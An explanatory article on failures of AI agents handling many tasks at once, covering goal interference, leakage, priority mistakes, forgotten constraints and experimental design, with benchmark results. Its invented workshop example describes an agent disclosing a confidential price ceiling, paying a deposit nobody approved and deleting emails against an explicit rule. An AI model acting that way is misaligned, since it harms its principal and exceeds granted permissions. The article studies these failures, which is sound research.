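# Failures of AI agents that work on many tasks at once

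## What does it mean for an agent to work on many tasks at once?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. People used to give an agent one task at a time. Many now assign more tasks before the first is finished, and the agent switches between them or passes them on to other agents. An agent that works this way can mix up the tasks, do them in a bad order, or lose track of an instruction for one task while working on another. Handling several tasks at once may cause some of these errors, but others would have happened anyway, since a single task also goes wrong if it is long enough.

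### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. To order groceries, it needs a program that reads its output, recognises a request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This program is called the harness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built AOS-Bench, a test of how agents manage a stream of jobs, treat the model and harness as a pair. The two are separable, though, and they ran models from three companies in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. So when an agent breaks an instruction, the fault may lie with the model, which did not follow an instruction in its input, or with the harness, which had stopped including it.

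Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, follow a cooking assistant through its work. The user wants a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, looks up the ingredients, checks the pantry inventory and orders whatever is missing. After each action it receives an observation, such as a list of recipes or the user's answer, and the growing record of actions and observations shapes what it does next. Siu and colleagues write the choice of an action at step t as

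a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's request, Tr is the record so far, and M is the agent's memory, which holds preferences and summaries that it keeps from one task to the next, such as the user's dietary restrictions. The "~" means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions.

The formula includes only one request, p. If a user gives the agent three jobs in one conversation, p becomes three requests and Tr becomes a single record that mixes the steps from all three. At every step, the model has to work out which parts of that record matter now.

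A model's context is everything it can see when it chooses its next step: instructions, conversation and tool results. Context has a maximum size, and several open tasks fill it faster than one. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of agents that do office work, gives the example of two tasks that each need 500 tokens of notes (a token is a word or a piece of one). An agent that does them in sequence needs 500 tokens at a time, while one that keeps both open needs 1,000, plus some more to track which task it is on and how the two depend on each other. When the space runs out, most harnesses replace the older text with a shorter summary, which always leaves something out. This is called compaction.

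An agent can save space in its context by handing part of the work to a subagent. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide for developers, defines subagents as agents with their own context, tools and instructions, under a coordinator. The coordinator, or main agent, sends a subagent a brief and gets a report back, so its own context doesn't have to hold the many steps in between.

### How the jobs pile up

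The simplest reason an agent ends up with several tasks at once is that a user doesn't wait for it to finish one before assigning another. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to process some files while it is still building a piece of software. Taking on both tasks makes sense because agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish, a web page to load, or a person to answer an email, and they can use that time to work on something else.

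Jobs also arrive without anyone typing a request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely but spend most of their time asleep. Such an agent wakes up when an event occurs, such as a scheduled task, the end of a background job or an automatic message from another program. It then does a stretch of work (a "run"), saves some information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. If every source of events could call the agent directly, two simultaneous events might start competing runs, and a crash might lose an event. Anthropic therefore recommends storing events in an inbox, which is a durable list. A worker process picks up events from the inbox and tracks the status of each.

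A task can stay open for days while the agent works on it for only a few minutes. The information the agent has about the task when it resumes depends on what the last run saved.

OpenAI sells an agent of this kind to the public. Its launch announcement from September 2026, *Introducing dots*, describes dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each dot has its own computer, works through the apps that the user connects, starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, lists jobs such as watching for a suspicious rise in an internet bill, looking for apartments within a budget, and rearranging volunteers' shifts for an event. Each of these jobs takes longer than an afternoon, and one household could easily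 have all three open at once.

*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a review written in the week of the launch, found that a user could have only one dot. Everything went through a single long conversation that mixed topics together and had no search. Voorhees's remedy was to move an idea into a separate thread in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once it had grown into a real project, and to let the dot manage it. OpenAI said it plans to allow several dots per user.

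### Four arrangements

"Many tasks at once" can mean different things. In the simplest arrangement, the agent finishes each task before it starts the next. Zhu and colleagues use an extreme form of this as their baseline, running each task separately with no other task running on the machine.

A user can also put several questions in one prompt, such as ten sums or ten reviews to classify, and get all the answers in one reply. The questions may well interfere with one another, but the model never leaves a question and returns to it hours later, and it usually takes no action between answers. Results from such prompts are therefore weak evidence about how an agent handles a task it has to leave and resume, such as a half-finished negotiation.

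Tasks are interleaved when one agent works on them in turn, leaving each unfinished and returning to it later. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test for coding agents, uses this pattern. The agent gets the first request for task A, then the first requests for B, C, D and E, then the second request for A, and so on, until it has to submit A. The whole session is one conversation, so the agent can mix up the tasks in its context. Each task has its own copy of the project's files, which keeps work on one from overwriting work on another. Jaye and colleagues set up a messier environment, closer to an office, in which up to 46 tasks are open together for hours. These tasks may share files, applications and communication channels, and progress on one can unblock another or interfere with it.

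In the remaining arrangement, a main agent gives the tasks to subagents, which work in parallel. Anthropic recommends this for tasks that need fresh contexts the developer can discard afterwards.

| Arrangement | Context | Saved memory | Files | Permissions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | Separate if the harness clears it between tasks; otherwise old text stays | Shared, if the agent has any | Usually shared | Usually shared | One task has the agent to itself; the rest wait |
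| Several questions in one prompt | Shared | Shared | Seldom matter | Seldom matter | One reply covers everything |
| Interleaved tasks in one context | Shared | Shared | Shared, unless each task has its own copy | Usually shared | One task moves; the others wait half done |
| Parallel subagents | Separate for each subagent; the main agent sees its briefs and their reports | Depends on the design | Usually shared | Can differ between subagents | Tasks move together and compete for the machine |

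Software mostly attaches permissions to whoever is acting, whereas people tend to think of them as belonging to a task ("you may use my card for the flight"). Siu and colleagues model permissions as links between a source, such as a user, a program or the agent itself, and the things it may access. For example, user A may open A's calendar but not B's. These links aren't tied to tasks, so an agent that can send email for one task can send email during all the others. Whether a particular email serves the current task has to be checked separately.

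Subagents have separate contexts, but they are not fully independent. In the shared runs of AOS-Bench, all the work had to fit into four processor cores and 8 GiB of working memory, however the agent divided it, so one heavy job could leave too little for another. Subagents also rely on the main agent to brief them, and they can't follow a rule that it leaves out. Developers can also choose to let subagents share information. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents a system in which parallel subagents write into shared memory and see each other's progress as it happens.

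Real systems combine these arrangements. Zhu and colleagues let every agent decide whether to do a job in its main session or start a subagent for it. Voorhees's dot was working on some projects in its own conversation and others in separate threads.

### One assistant, three open jobs

An invented example makes the possible failures easier to tell apart. The owner of a small furniture workshop has an assistant agent with access to the firm's email, calendar, files and payment card. The owner is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. On a Tuesday morning the agent has three jobs open:

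- Agree a price with a supplier for a year's worth of oak. The owner will go up to €40,000, and the supplier must not find that out.
- Clear a mailbox of 3,000 messages, and delete nothing without asking.
- Book a trip to Milan, where a client wants to meet the owner the next day. The airline is holding a seat until noon.

Keeping the €40,000 secret and following the rule about deletion are constraints, which are limits on how the agent may do a task. The supplier takes an hour to answer each offer, so the agent interleaves the three jobs in one context, working on the others while it waits.

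Goal interference occurs when the aim or habits of one task change how the agent does another. Suppose the agent comes across the supplier's latest offer, €38,500, while clearing the mailbox. The mailbox task is meant to reduce the number of waiting messages, and accepting the offer would close the thread, so the agent accepts. If it had only been negotiating, it would have continued for another round. The interference is hard to spot from outside because the price is within budget and the owner may never learn that a better one was available.

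Leakage is the use of an instruction, fact or permission from one task in another. Suppose one of the 3,000 messages is a routine question from the supplier about delivery dates. The agent answers it and, trying to be helpful, includes the owner's note on the oak order, which contains the price ceiling. The agent had kept that figure out of every offer it wrote, but disclosed it while doing what looked like mailbox work. Permissions can leak in the same way. If the owner has said that the agent may pay for the trip without checking back, and the agent takes this as permission to pay the supplier a deposit, it has spent money that nobody approved. Jaye and colleagues give a milder case, in which an agent has both a sales report and an engineering report open and is told to "update the Q4 spreadsheet", but it is unclear which report's spreadsheet is meant.

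An agent makes a priority mistake when it works on the wrong task, or acts on a task too early, too late or not at all. Suppose an agent has to sort a mailbox and book a trip, and the airline is holding a seat until noon. If the agent is still sorting newsletters at noon, the airline releases the seat. The agent may have done nothing wrong in sorting the mailbox, and it may book the trip competently at one o'clock, but it has to book a worse flight because it acted too late. It would also be a priority mistake to act too early, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket before the client has confirmed the meeting.

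By the afternoon the context is full of fares and offers, and the harness compacts it. The new summary records that the agent has sorted 1,900 of the 3,000 messages, but it omits the rule about deletion. The agent goes back to the mailbox and deletes 400 newsletters. Compaction is only one cause of forgotten constraints like this one. The model might also fail to apply a rule that is still in its context, several hours back in the conversation.

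These four kinds are grouped by what goes wrong for the owner, and a single mistake can belong to two of them. Jaye and colleagues group by cause instead: context that fills up, information from one task that contaminates another, complicated dependencies between tasks, and the effort of repeatedly deciding what to do next. The four kinds also don't cover everything. Chang and colleagues saw agents lose track of their progress on a task, which need not break any rule and may just leave the job unfinished. Whether any of this counts as misalignment or only as error is a separate question, as is how much of it would have happened with a single job of the same length.

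Most tests of agents would not capture a day like that Tuesday. Two well-known ones, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, typically score one task at a time. If the agent starts each task with a clean context, there is no second goal to interfere, no secret from another task to leak and no other deadline to miss. The agent can still forget a rule during a long task, but not because another task interfered. An agent could pass separate tests of the oak negotiation, the mailbox and the Milan trip and still fail the owner when all three are open at once.

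## How can errors caused by juggling be told from errors that more work brings anyway?

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, and its tasks have no effect on each other. A user who gives it ten tasks is much likelier to see a broken rule than a user who gives it one, just as ten rolls of a die are likelier to include a six than one roll. If each of N tasks has a violation rate p, the chance of at least one violation is

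P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single task goes without a violation, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N do. With p = 2% and N = 10, the chance of at least one violation is 18.3%. It would be the same if the ten tasks were done in ten separate sessions, so juggling adds nothing to it.

Now suppose that sessions with ten open tasks contain a violation 30% of the time. Solving the formula for p gives about 3.5% per task, so the rise that needs explaining is from 2% to 3.5%, not from 2% to 30%. Making the agent finish each job before it starts the next will prevent violations if open tasks make each other riskier, but not if violations only accumulate as tasks are added.

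The 3.5% figure is based on the assumption that tasks fail independently, but they may not. An agent might misread a general rule at the start of a session and then break it in all ten tasks. If that happened in 3.5% of sessions and nothing else went wrong, the rate per task would still be 3.5%, but only 3.5% of sessions would contain a violation. An experimenter therefore has to count both the tasks that went wrong and the sessions that contained a violation.

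### A total that can only rise

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested in *CIMemories* whether language models keep personal facts out of messages where they don't belong. They invented ten people, each with about 147 facts on record, such as an income, a diagnosis or the number of a divorce case. For each person, the models had about 46 messages to write, for example to a landlord or a bank. A fact could be necessary in one message and out of place in another. As the number of messages grew from 1 to 40, the share of facts that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disclosed in the wrong message rose from 0.1% to 9.6%.

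GPT-5 never worked on the 40 tasks at once, so juggling them can't explain why the total number of leaked facts rose. Each task was a separate prompt, with the person's stored facts at the top and one message to write. The tasks shared a memory but no conversation, so nothing that happened in one could affect another. The total rose because Mireshghallah and colleagues count a fact as "leaked" if the model ever discloses it in a task where it should have held it back. Under that rule, another task can add to the total but can never reduce it.

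However, the simple formula gives only about 3.9% for 40 tasks with an equal, independent risk of 0.1%, not 9.6%. Unequal risks could explain the difference. If 39 tasks carry a risk of 0.1% and one carries 6%, the combined risk is 9.6%, and a test that starts with one of the 39 will begin at 0.1%. This explanation requires the first task to have been safer than average. The combined risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, so the average risk over the 40 tasks must have been at least 0.24%.

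The risk of a leak in *CIMemories* varied widely between tasks. The paper breaks down GPT-5's leaks by task and type of fact, counting a fact as leaked if it was revealed in any of five attempts. In one task, GPT-5 leaked nothing in seven of the nine types and at most 1.4% in the other two. In another, it leaked a third of the employment facts that should have stayed out of the message.

Repeating the same prompts also raised the total, with GPT-5's leaks reaching 25.1% after five attempts at each task. Only accumulation can explain this rise, because these were fresh attempts at unchanged tasks. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five attempts would have given 39.6%. The total was lower because some facts leak repeatedly while others rarely do, and each leaked fact counts only once. Unequal risks can therefore make a total higher or lower than the formula predicts, depending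 on whether the tasks or the facts differ.

An agent that did all 40 jobs in one conversation could produce the same rising curve, and the curve alone wouldn't show whether the jobs had interfered with one another.

### When the risk per item really does rise

*SWE-IF* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions when writing code, found that when a task had three or more instructions, most advanced models followed all of them less than half the time. The paper attributes the drop to the success rates for each instruction multiplying together. This is plausible, since a model that follows a single instruction 79% of the time would follow all three of a set of independent instructions only 49% of the time.

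A better test is to measure the success rates separately and check whether their product matches the observed result. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, did this with writing tasks that carried one to ten rules, such as a length limit or a banned word. They kept the task description the same as they added rules, chose rules that didn't conflict, and used a program to check compliance. Then they predicted how often a model would satisfy all ten rules. Multiplying the success rates of rules given alone produced predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average, but the error fell to 2 points when they used the rates for the same rules given alongside nine others.

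So multiplying the rates worked, but the rates themselves had changed. In a similar test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. These are models from 2024, and Harada and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering did better. The experiment is good evidence that an instruction can become harder to follow alongside others, but the rules all applied to a single piece of text, not to tasks that an agent leaves and resumes.

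Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied a related question about batched items in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models a single prompt with up to 2,000 small items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. To keep difficulty constant, they used only items that every model had got right when given them one at a time. At 1,000 items or more, no model got the total right more than 40% of the time.

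Accumulated errors could explain much of that apparent collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of items right will get all of 1,000 right only 37% of the time, and one wrong item is usually enough to make a total wrong. Accumulation probably doesn't explain everything, because some models made far more than one mistake per 1,000 items. When Chen and colleagues also asked for the individual answers, the runs in which Grok 4 Fast made mistakes contained 117 wrong items on average.

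### Unequal tasks can imitate a change in risk

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant chance of failure at each step. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. In 2026, Ord concluded that this chance probably falls as a task goes on, because a falling chance fitted later data better.

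Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such data can't establish this, because the long and short tasks are different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk at every step and the other half 1%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 30 steps, nearly all the attempts still going are at the lower-risk tasks, so the average risk at the next step is about 1.5%. The average has fallen by almost three quarters even though the risk within each task stayed the same.

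Tests of juggling are open to the same mistake in the other direction. If sessions with many tasks include harder ones, the average violation rate will go up even if the tasks don't interfere with each other. Zhao avoided this by running the same task in two settings and scoring the part they shared. The task was a chain of small sums, each using the result of the one before. Qwen3-8B, an open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at a length of 24 steps and eight times each at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got all 24 of these shared steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs but only 573 of the 800 long ones.

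To check that this wasn't chance, Zhao compared the short and long versions of each chain. The short version did better in 65 chains, the long version did better in 17, and 18 tied. If length made no difference, either version would be equally likely to do better. Zhao also flipped the sign of each difference at random, thousands of times, and the average hardly ever came out as large as the real one.

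In a follow-up on the same model, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps made little difference. On a model from another family, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. More work therefore involves several changes, and an experimenter who adds whole tasks makes them all at once.

### What else changes when tasks are added

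At least six other things tend to change when an agent gets more tasks, and each can raise the number of errors even if no task interferes with another.

| What changes | How it can add errors | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | The model has to use a rule or fact from a longer text | Add neutral text to the single-task run until the lengths match |
| Number of instructions | Each instruction adds a chance to fail, and may make the others harder to follow | Give the single task the same number of compatible instructions |
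| Compaction | A summary leaves out a rule | Turn compaction off everywhere, or force it at the same points in every run |
| Time and compute limits | Each task gets fewer steps, or less time on the machine | Give each task the same budget that it has when it runs alone |
| Task mix | Larger sessions include harder or riskier tasks | Score the same task in every setting, and choose its companions at random |
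| Number of actions | More emails or deletions give more chances to break a rule | Count violations per opportunity as well as per task |

Forcing compaction at the same points makes the number of summaries equal, but three live tasks are harder to summarise than one task and some padding. If the summary drops the rule about the mailbox to make room for flight times, the tasks have competed for space. That competition is part of juggling, so an experiment on juggling shouldn't remove it entirely. It is better to run the comparison both with and without compaction. An effect that appears only with compaction suggests a problem in the harness rather than in how the model handles a full record.

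Time limits can also hide violations. If an agent runs out of time before it reaches the mailbox, it won't delete any emails without asking. Mireshghallah and colleagues met a version of this problem in *CIMemories*. Of the eight main models they compared, GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts (14.8%), but it also included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. They therefore report both figures, and a test of juggling should likewise report how much of the task the agent completed.

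### Choosing the filler

Context length is the hardest of the six to control, because researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. If that is right, any comparison between one task and ten is unfair unless their context lengths match.

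Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for simple retrieval. Small open models had to find a code number in a text, and Liu varied what surrounded it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 32,000 tokens, the results were:

- With neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the model answered correctly at least 96% of the time.
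- With the same text hidden from the model but its positions kept, accuracy fell to about half. This is the kind of masking that Du and colleagues had used to isolate length.
- With statements in the same form as the one it was looking for, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy was no higher than 21%.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu tested retrieval with models far smaller than those that run most agents, and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced the same small model's score from 59% to 36%, while visible neutral text of the same length lowered it by less than two points. Blank space and hidden text are evidently strange inputs that hurt performance apart from their length, so the filler should be neutral text that the model can see.

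Neutral text also has a weakness, because it doesn't resemble the records of another task. Two supplier negotiations contain similar names, prices and promises, which may compete for the model's attention even if one negotiation has already ended. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) addresses this by surrounding a mathematics problem with several kinds of filler: other problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, and unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. An experiment on juggling could use the records of finished tasks as filler.

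### Three versions of the same task

The furniture workshop's mailbox job, with its rule against deleting anything without asking, can serve as an example. A fair experiment would run it in three versions:

- **Alone:** the agent has only the mailbox to clear.
- **Filler:** the agent has only the mailbox to clear, but neutral text appears in its context at the points where the other jobs would have interrupted it, and in the same amount.
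- **Live tasks:** the agent clears the mailbox while the oak negotiation and the trip to Milan are also open.

All three conditions use the same messages, rule, model, harness and mailbox budget, and only the mailbox counts towards the score. The difference between *alone* and *filler* is then the effect of length. The difference between *filler* and *live tasks* is the effect of concurrency, provided that the other controls hold. If the agent breaks the rule in 2% of runs alone, 2.5% with filler and 3.5% with live tasks, length accounts for 0.5 percentage points and concurrency for 1.

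A further version, using records of finished negotiations and trips as filler, would separate two possible causes of the concurrency effect. If finished jobs do as much harm as live ones, the harm comes from having similar text in the context, and removing that text should help. If live jobs do more harm, the extra harm comes from their being unfinished.

Existing tests tend to lack a comparison version that replaces the other tasks with filler. Chang and colleagues matched the requests, the scoring tests and the budgets for each stage of the main task, but their interrupted sessions used 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens as the uninterrupted ones.

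### How many runs it takes

Small rates need large experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 2% and p₂ = 3.5%, this gives about 1,860 runs per version, or 5,580 for all three. If filler alone raises the rate to 2.5%, detecting the smaller remaining rise to 3.5% takes about 4,560 runs per version.

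Scoring all ten tasks in a session reduces the number of sessions needed, but each task adds less information than a separate run would, because tasks in the same session tend to go wrong together. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scored tasks per session and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tasks and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,860 runs become about 3,540 scored tasks.

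An experimenter can also choose situations that make the agent more likely to break the rule. If the rates were 20% and 35% instead of 2% and 3.5%, about 135 independent runs per version would be enough. The experiment would then measure the effect in those situations, but its size in ordinary use would remain unknown.

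## Do agents finish less of a task when other tasks interrupt it?

Coding agents finish less of their work when other tasks interrupt it. Chang and colleagues tested seven of these agents in *Switch-SWE*. On average, the agents completed 46% of their tasks without interruptions and 34% when four other unfinished tasks interrupted them. It is less certain that the interruptions themselves caused the drop, because interrupted sessions are also much longer.

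### The same task, with and without interruptions

Chang and colleagues built 200 tasks from the histories of 19 Python repositories (the collections of files that make up software projects). The agent receives each task as a series of requests, much as a developer asks for more during a review. In one task, from a library called AnyIO, the first request is for a way to start a program in its own session. The next is for a way to pass that program files that are already open, and the last is for the two features to work together. An agent that has lost track of the first request by then will probably fail.

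Each agent did every task twice, starting afresh each time, once without interruption and once interleaved with four other tasks from the same repository. The five interleaved tasks shared one conversation, but each had its own copy of the files. A typical interrupted session had 22 requests, 15 switches between tasks and three returns to the task being scored.

The main task's requests had the same wording in both versions. Every request named the folder to work in, so the agent didn't have to guess which task the user meant, though it got no reminder of where it had left off. Naming the folder makes the test easier than ordinary use, where a user may just write "now fix the other thing".

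At the end, Chang and colleagues applied the agent's changes for the main task to a clean copy of the project and ran tests that the agent hadn't seen. For the AnyIO task, 10 of these tests check the new features and 18 check that old ones still work. An agent that fails a single test fails the whole task, so the scores measure how many tasks an agent completed, with no credit for nearly finished ones.

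| Model and harness | Completed, uninterrupted (%) | Completed, interrupted (%) | Gap (points) | Gap, nearby work | Gap, distant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
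| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 45.7 | 34.2 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

Every agent did worse when interrupted. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 22% fewer tasks, the same relative loss as Claude Opus 5. Gemini's drop was only 6.5 points because it completed fewer tasks even without interruptions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed almost a third fewer tasks when interrupted.

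In the ranking, GLM-5.3 rose from third place to first, and the other six agents kept their order. But GLM-5.3 leads Claude Opus 5 by only three tasks out of 200, and it may have gained that lead partly by neglecting the other work, which didn't count towards the score. According to the paper's workload table, GLM-5.3 called its model an average of 69 times per session, excluding its resumed work on the main task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in the same harness, made 282 such calls. The table is inconsistent with the paper's text in places, so GLM-5.3's figure could be a mistake.

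Chance is unlikely to explain the average gap, even though each agent attempted each task only once per version. Chang and colleagues later repeated the uninterrupted runs for two agents with an add-on that has little to do when only one task is open, and the overall scores moved by at most one point. A bigger worry is that they chose the tasks partly by how a fixed set of agents had done on earlier runs. If that favoured tasks that agents can do without interruption but not with it, the gap would be smaller on tasks picked at random.

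### Distant work does more harm

For half of the main tasks, the interrupting work was nearby, meaning that it changed different files in at least one of the same folders. For the other half, it was distant, meaning that it shared no folders with the main task. The gap averaged 8.1 points with nearby work and 14.9 with distant work, and it was larger with distant work for all seven agents.

This is surprising because text that resembled the target did the most damage when Liu tested simple retrieval, which suggests that work on neighbouring code would be the most confusing. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may leave the agent with knowledge it can reuse, since an agent that has just read the neighbouring files knows that part of the project better when it returns.

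However, the two halves contain different main tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the result. They don't seem to differ much in difficulty, since five of the seven agents did slightly better on the "distant" tasks without interruptions. But a task that is easy to do in one go can still be hard to resume. A fairer test would interrupt the same main task with nearby work in one run and distant work in another.

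### Is it the interruptions or the longer session?

Because each task had its own files, the shared conversation is the main route by which one task could affect another.

That conversation gets very long, but the 4.5- to 11.1-fold rise in tokens overstates how much longer the agent's context was when it worked on the main task, because it includes all the work on the other four. (The averages in the paper's table work out at a 3.1- to 11.9-fold rise.) Dividing tokens by model calls gives a better idea:

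- **Kimi K3** processed about 67,000 tokens per call when uninterrupted, and 84,000 when it resumed the main task after an interruption. Its gap was 13.5 points.
- **GLM-5.3** went from 52,000 to 132,000, and its gap was 6.0 points.
- **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** went from 77,000 to 211,000, and its gap was 15.0 points.

The agents whose context grew most weren't always the ones whose performance fell most, which suggests that context length may not be the only cause. This is weak evidence, since the models differ in how well they handle long text, and an uninterrupted session includes early calls when the context is still short.

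No version of the experiment kept context length equal by adding neutral filler or records of finished tasks. The 11.5-point difference therefore combines the effects of at least three things: a longer context, similar material from other tasks, and the need to resume an unfinished task.

The results also reflect the effects of compaction, because each harness used its usual compaction method and a longer conversation gives it more to compact. Time limits may also matter. An agent had 15 minutes for each request and could continue after running out of time at most three times in a session. If the other tasks used up those continuations, the agent had none left for the main task.

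Two sessions suggest that losing track of a task is at least part of the problem. In one, an agent fulfilled a later request but not an earlier one. In the other, an agent fixed the right code, but when it was time to submit, it looked through the changes for all five tasks and never delivered a usable result. A context manager that hides the other tasks' history also nearly closed the gap for two agents. But hiding that history both shortens the context and removes competing material, so either or both could explain the improvement.

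The cause may not matter much to a user deciding whether to interrupt an agent, because starting a separate conversation for each coding task avoids the problem whatever its cause.

### When the tasks share files, and when they are easy

Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, ran a smaller comparison with ten pairs of coding requests, where both requests in a pair changed the same files. When the agent worked on each request undisturbed, it completed both in nine of the ten pairs. When it got both in one session and worked in one folder, it completed both in seven. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the larger experiment's result.

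Interruptions seem to affect easy tasks much less. Tian and colleagues also gave the agent 30 pairs of everyday errands in simulated apps, with irrelevant messages and repeated alerts mixed in. The two errands in a pair never used the same app. Working in a single session, the agent completed 28 of the 30 pairs. There was no undisturbed run for comparison, but handling the errands together can have caused at most two failures.

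### Office work with a longer list

Jaye and colleagues raised the number of tasks instead of interrupting one. They took 46 office tasks from OSWorld, such as editing spreadsheets and slides, and gave an agent about 12, 23, 35 or all 46 in a single session. They tested three agents: UFO2, which operates Windows applications; OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a model from March 2025; and a hierarchical version of computer-use-preview.

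| Agent | About 12 tasks | About 23 | About 35 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Hierarchical computer-use-preview | 25.0% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% |

Jaye and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic" and attribute it to the agents handling many tasks at once. But computer-use-preview completed too few tasks to support that conclusion. It finished two of 12 tasks (16.7%) in the small session and four of 46 (8.7%) in the large one. If it had finished one task in the small session instead of two, its score there would have been 8.3%, and there would have been no decline.

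All three agents completed more tasks in the largest session than in the smallest. UFO2 went from one to two, and the hierarchical agent from three to six or seven. But they completed a smaller share of the list, and a fixed time limit alone could cause that. Each experiment could last six hours, and nothing in the paper suggests that the limit grew with the number of tasks. A six-hour limit allows 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks but less than eight minutes with 46. The limit of 25,000 tool calls is less likely to have mattered, since Jaye and colleagues expect such a session to take 500 to 1,500 steps or somewhat more.

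The results also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to load. Two tables in the paper appear to describe the same set-up, in which UFO2 does all the tasks for one application in each session. UFO2 completes two of the 46 tasks in one table and five in the other. That difference is larger than the difference between its results under the lightest and heaviest loads.

The design would have two problems even with better agents. Sessions of different sizes used different samples of tasks, and no run gave an agent one task alone, so it is impossible to tell which failures came from having a longer list. The agents also got their tasks in one long prompt, so they could work straight down the list without leaving any task half done. *AOS-Bench* does include runs of each task alone, and systems differ widely in how much of their solo performance they keep on a busy shared machine.

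### Several problems in one prompt

In a simpler experiment without tools or files, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025, *REST*) joined several questions from existing tests into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. They ran 34 models on seven tests, with up to five questions per prompt for hard material and up to 12 for easy material. Every question appeared once in each position, so its place in the list couldn't favour it overall.

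The effect depended heavily on difficulty. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The scores for "together" are averages over all prompts with more than one question.

| Model | GSM8K alone | GSM8K together | AIME 2024 alone | AIME 2024 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 93.9% | 79.2% | 34.1% |
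| o4-mini | 93.7% | 93.1% | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 26.6% |

These scores count individual questions, so the fall isn't just due to having more chances to make a mistake. The models didn't simply run out of room either, since two smaller models' scores hardly changed when Pan and colleagues raised the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. But some of the loss came from how answers were extracted for scoring. One small model's score on joined questions from a third mathematics test rose from 67% to 71% when another model extracted the answers instead of a fixed rule.

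DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions. Skipped questions and faulty reasoning together accounted for 42% of its losses on AIME. Models did better on questions near the start of a prompt than on those near the end, and better when the easy questions came first. Some of the models with the largest losses reasoned at great length about the first question. Models trained to reason briefly had smaller losses.

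In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much the same with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Its score on the AIME mathematics test fell from 74% with one problem per prompt to 27% with ten, even though it had ample room in its context. Its reasoning was only 3% longer for all ten problems together than for one, so each problem got about a tenth of the usual reasoning. On an easier mathematics test, where less reasoning is needed, the score fell only from 98% to 90%.

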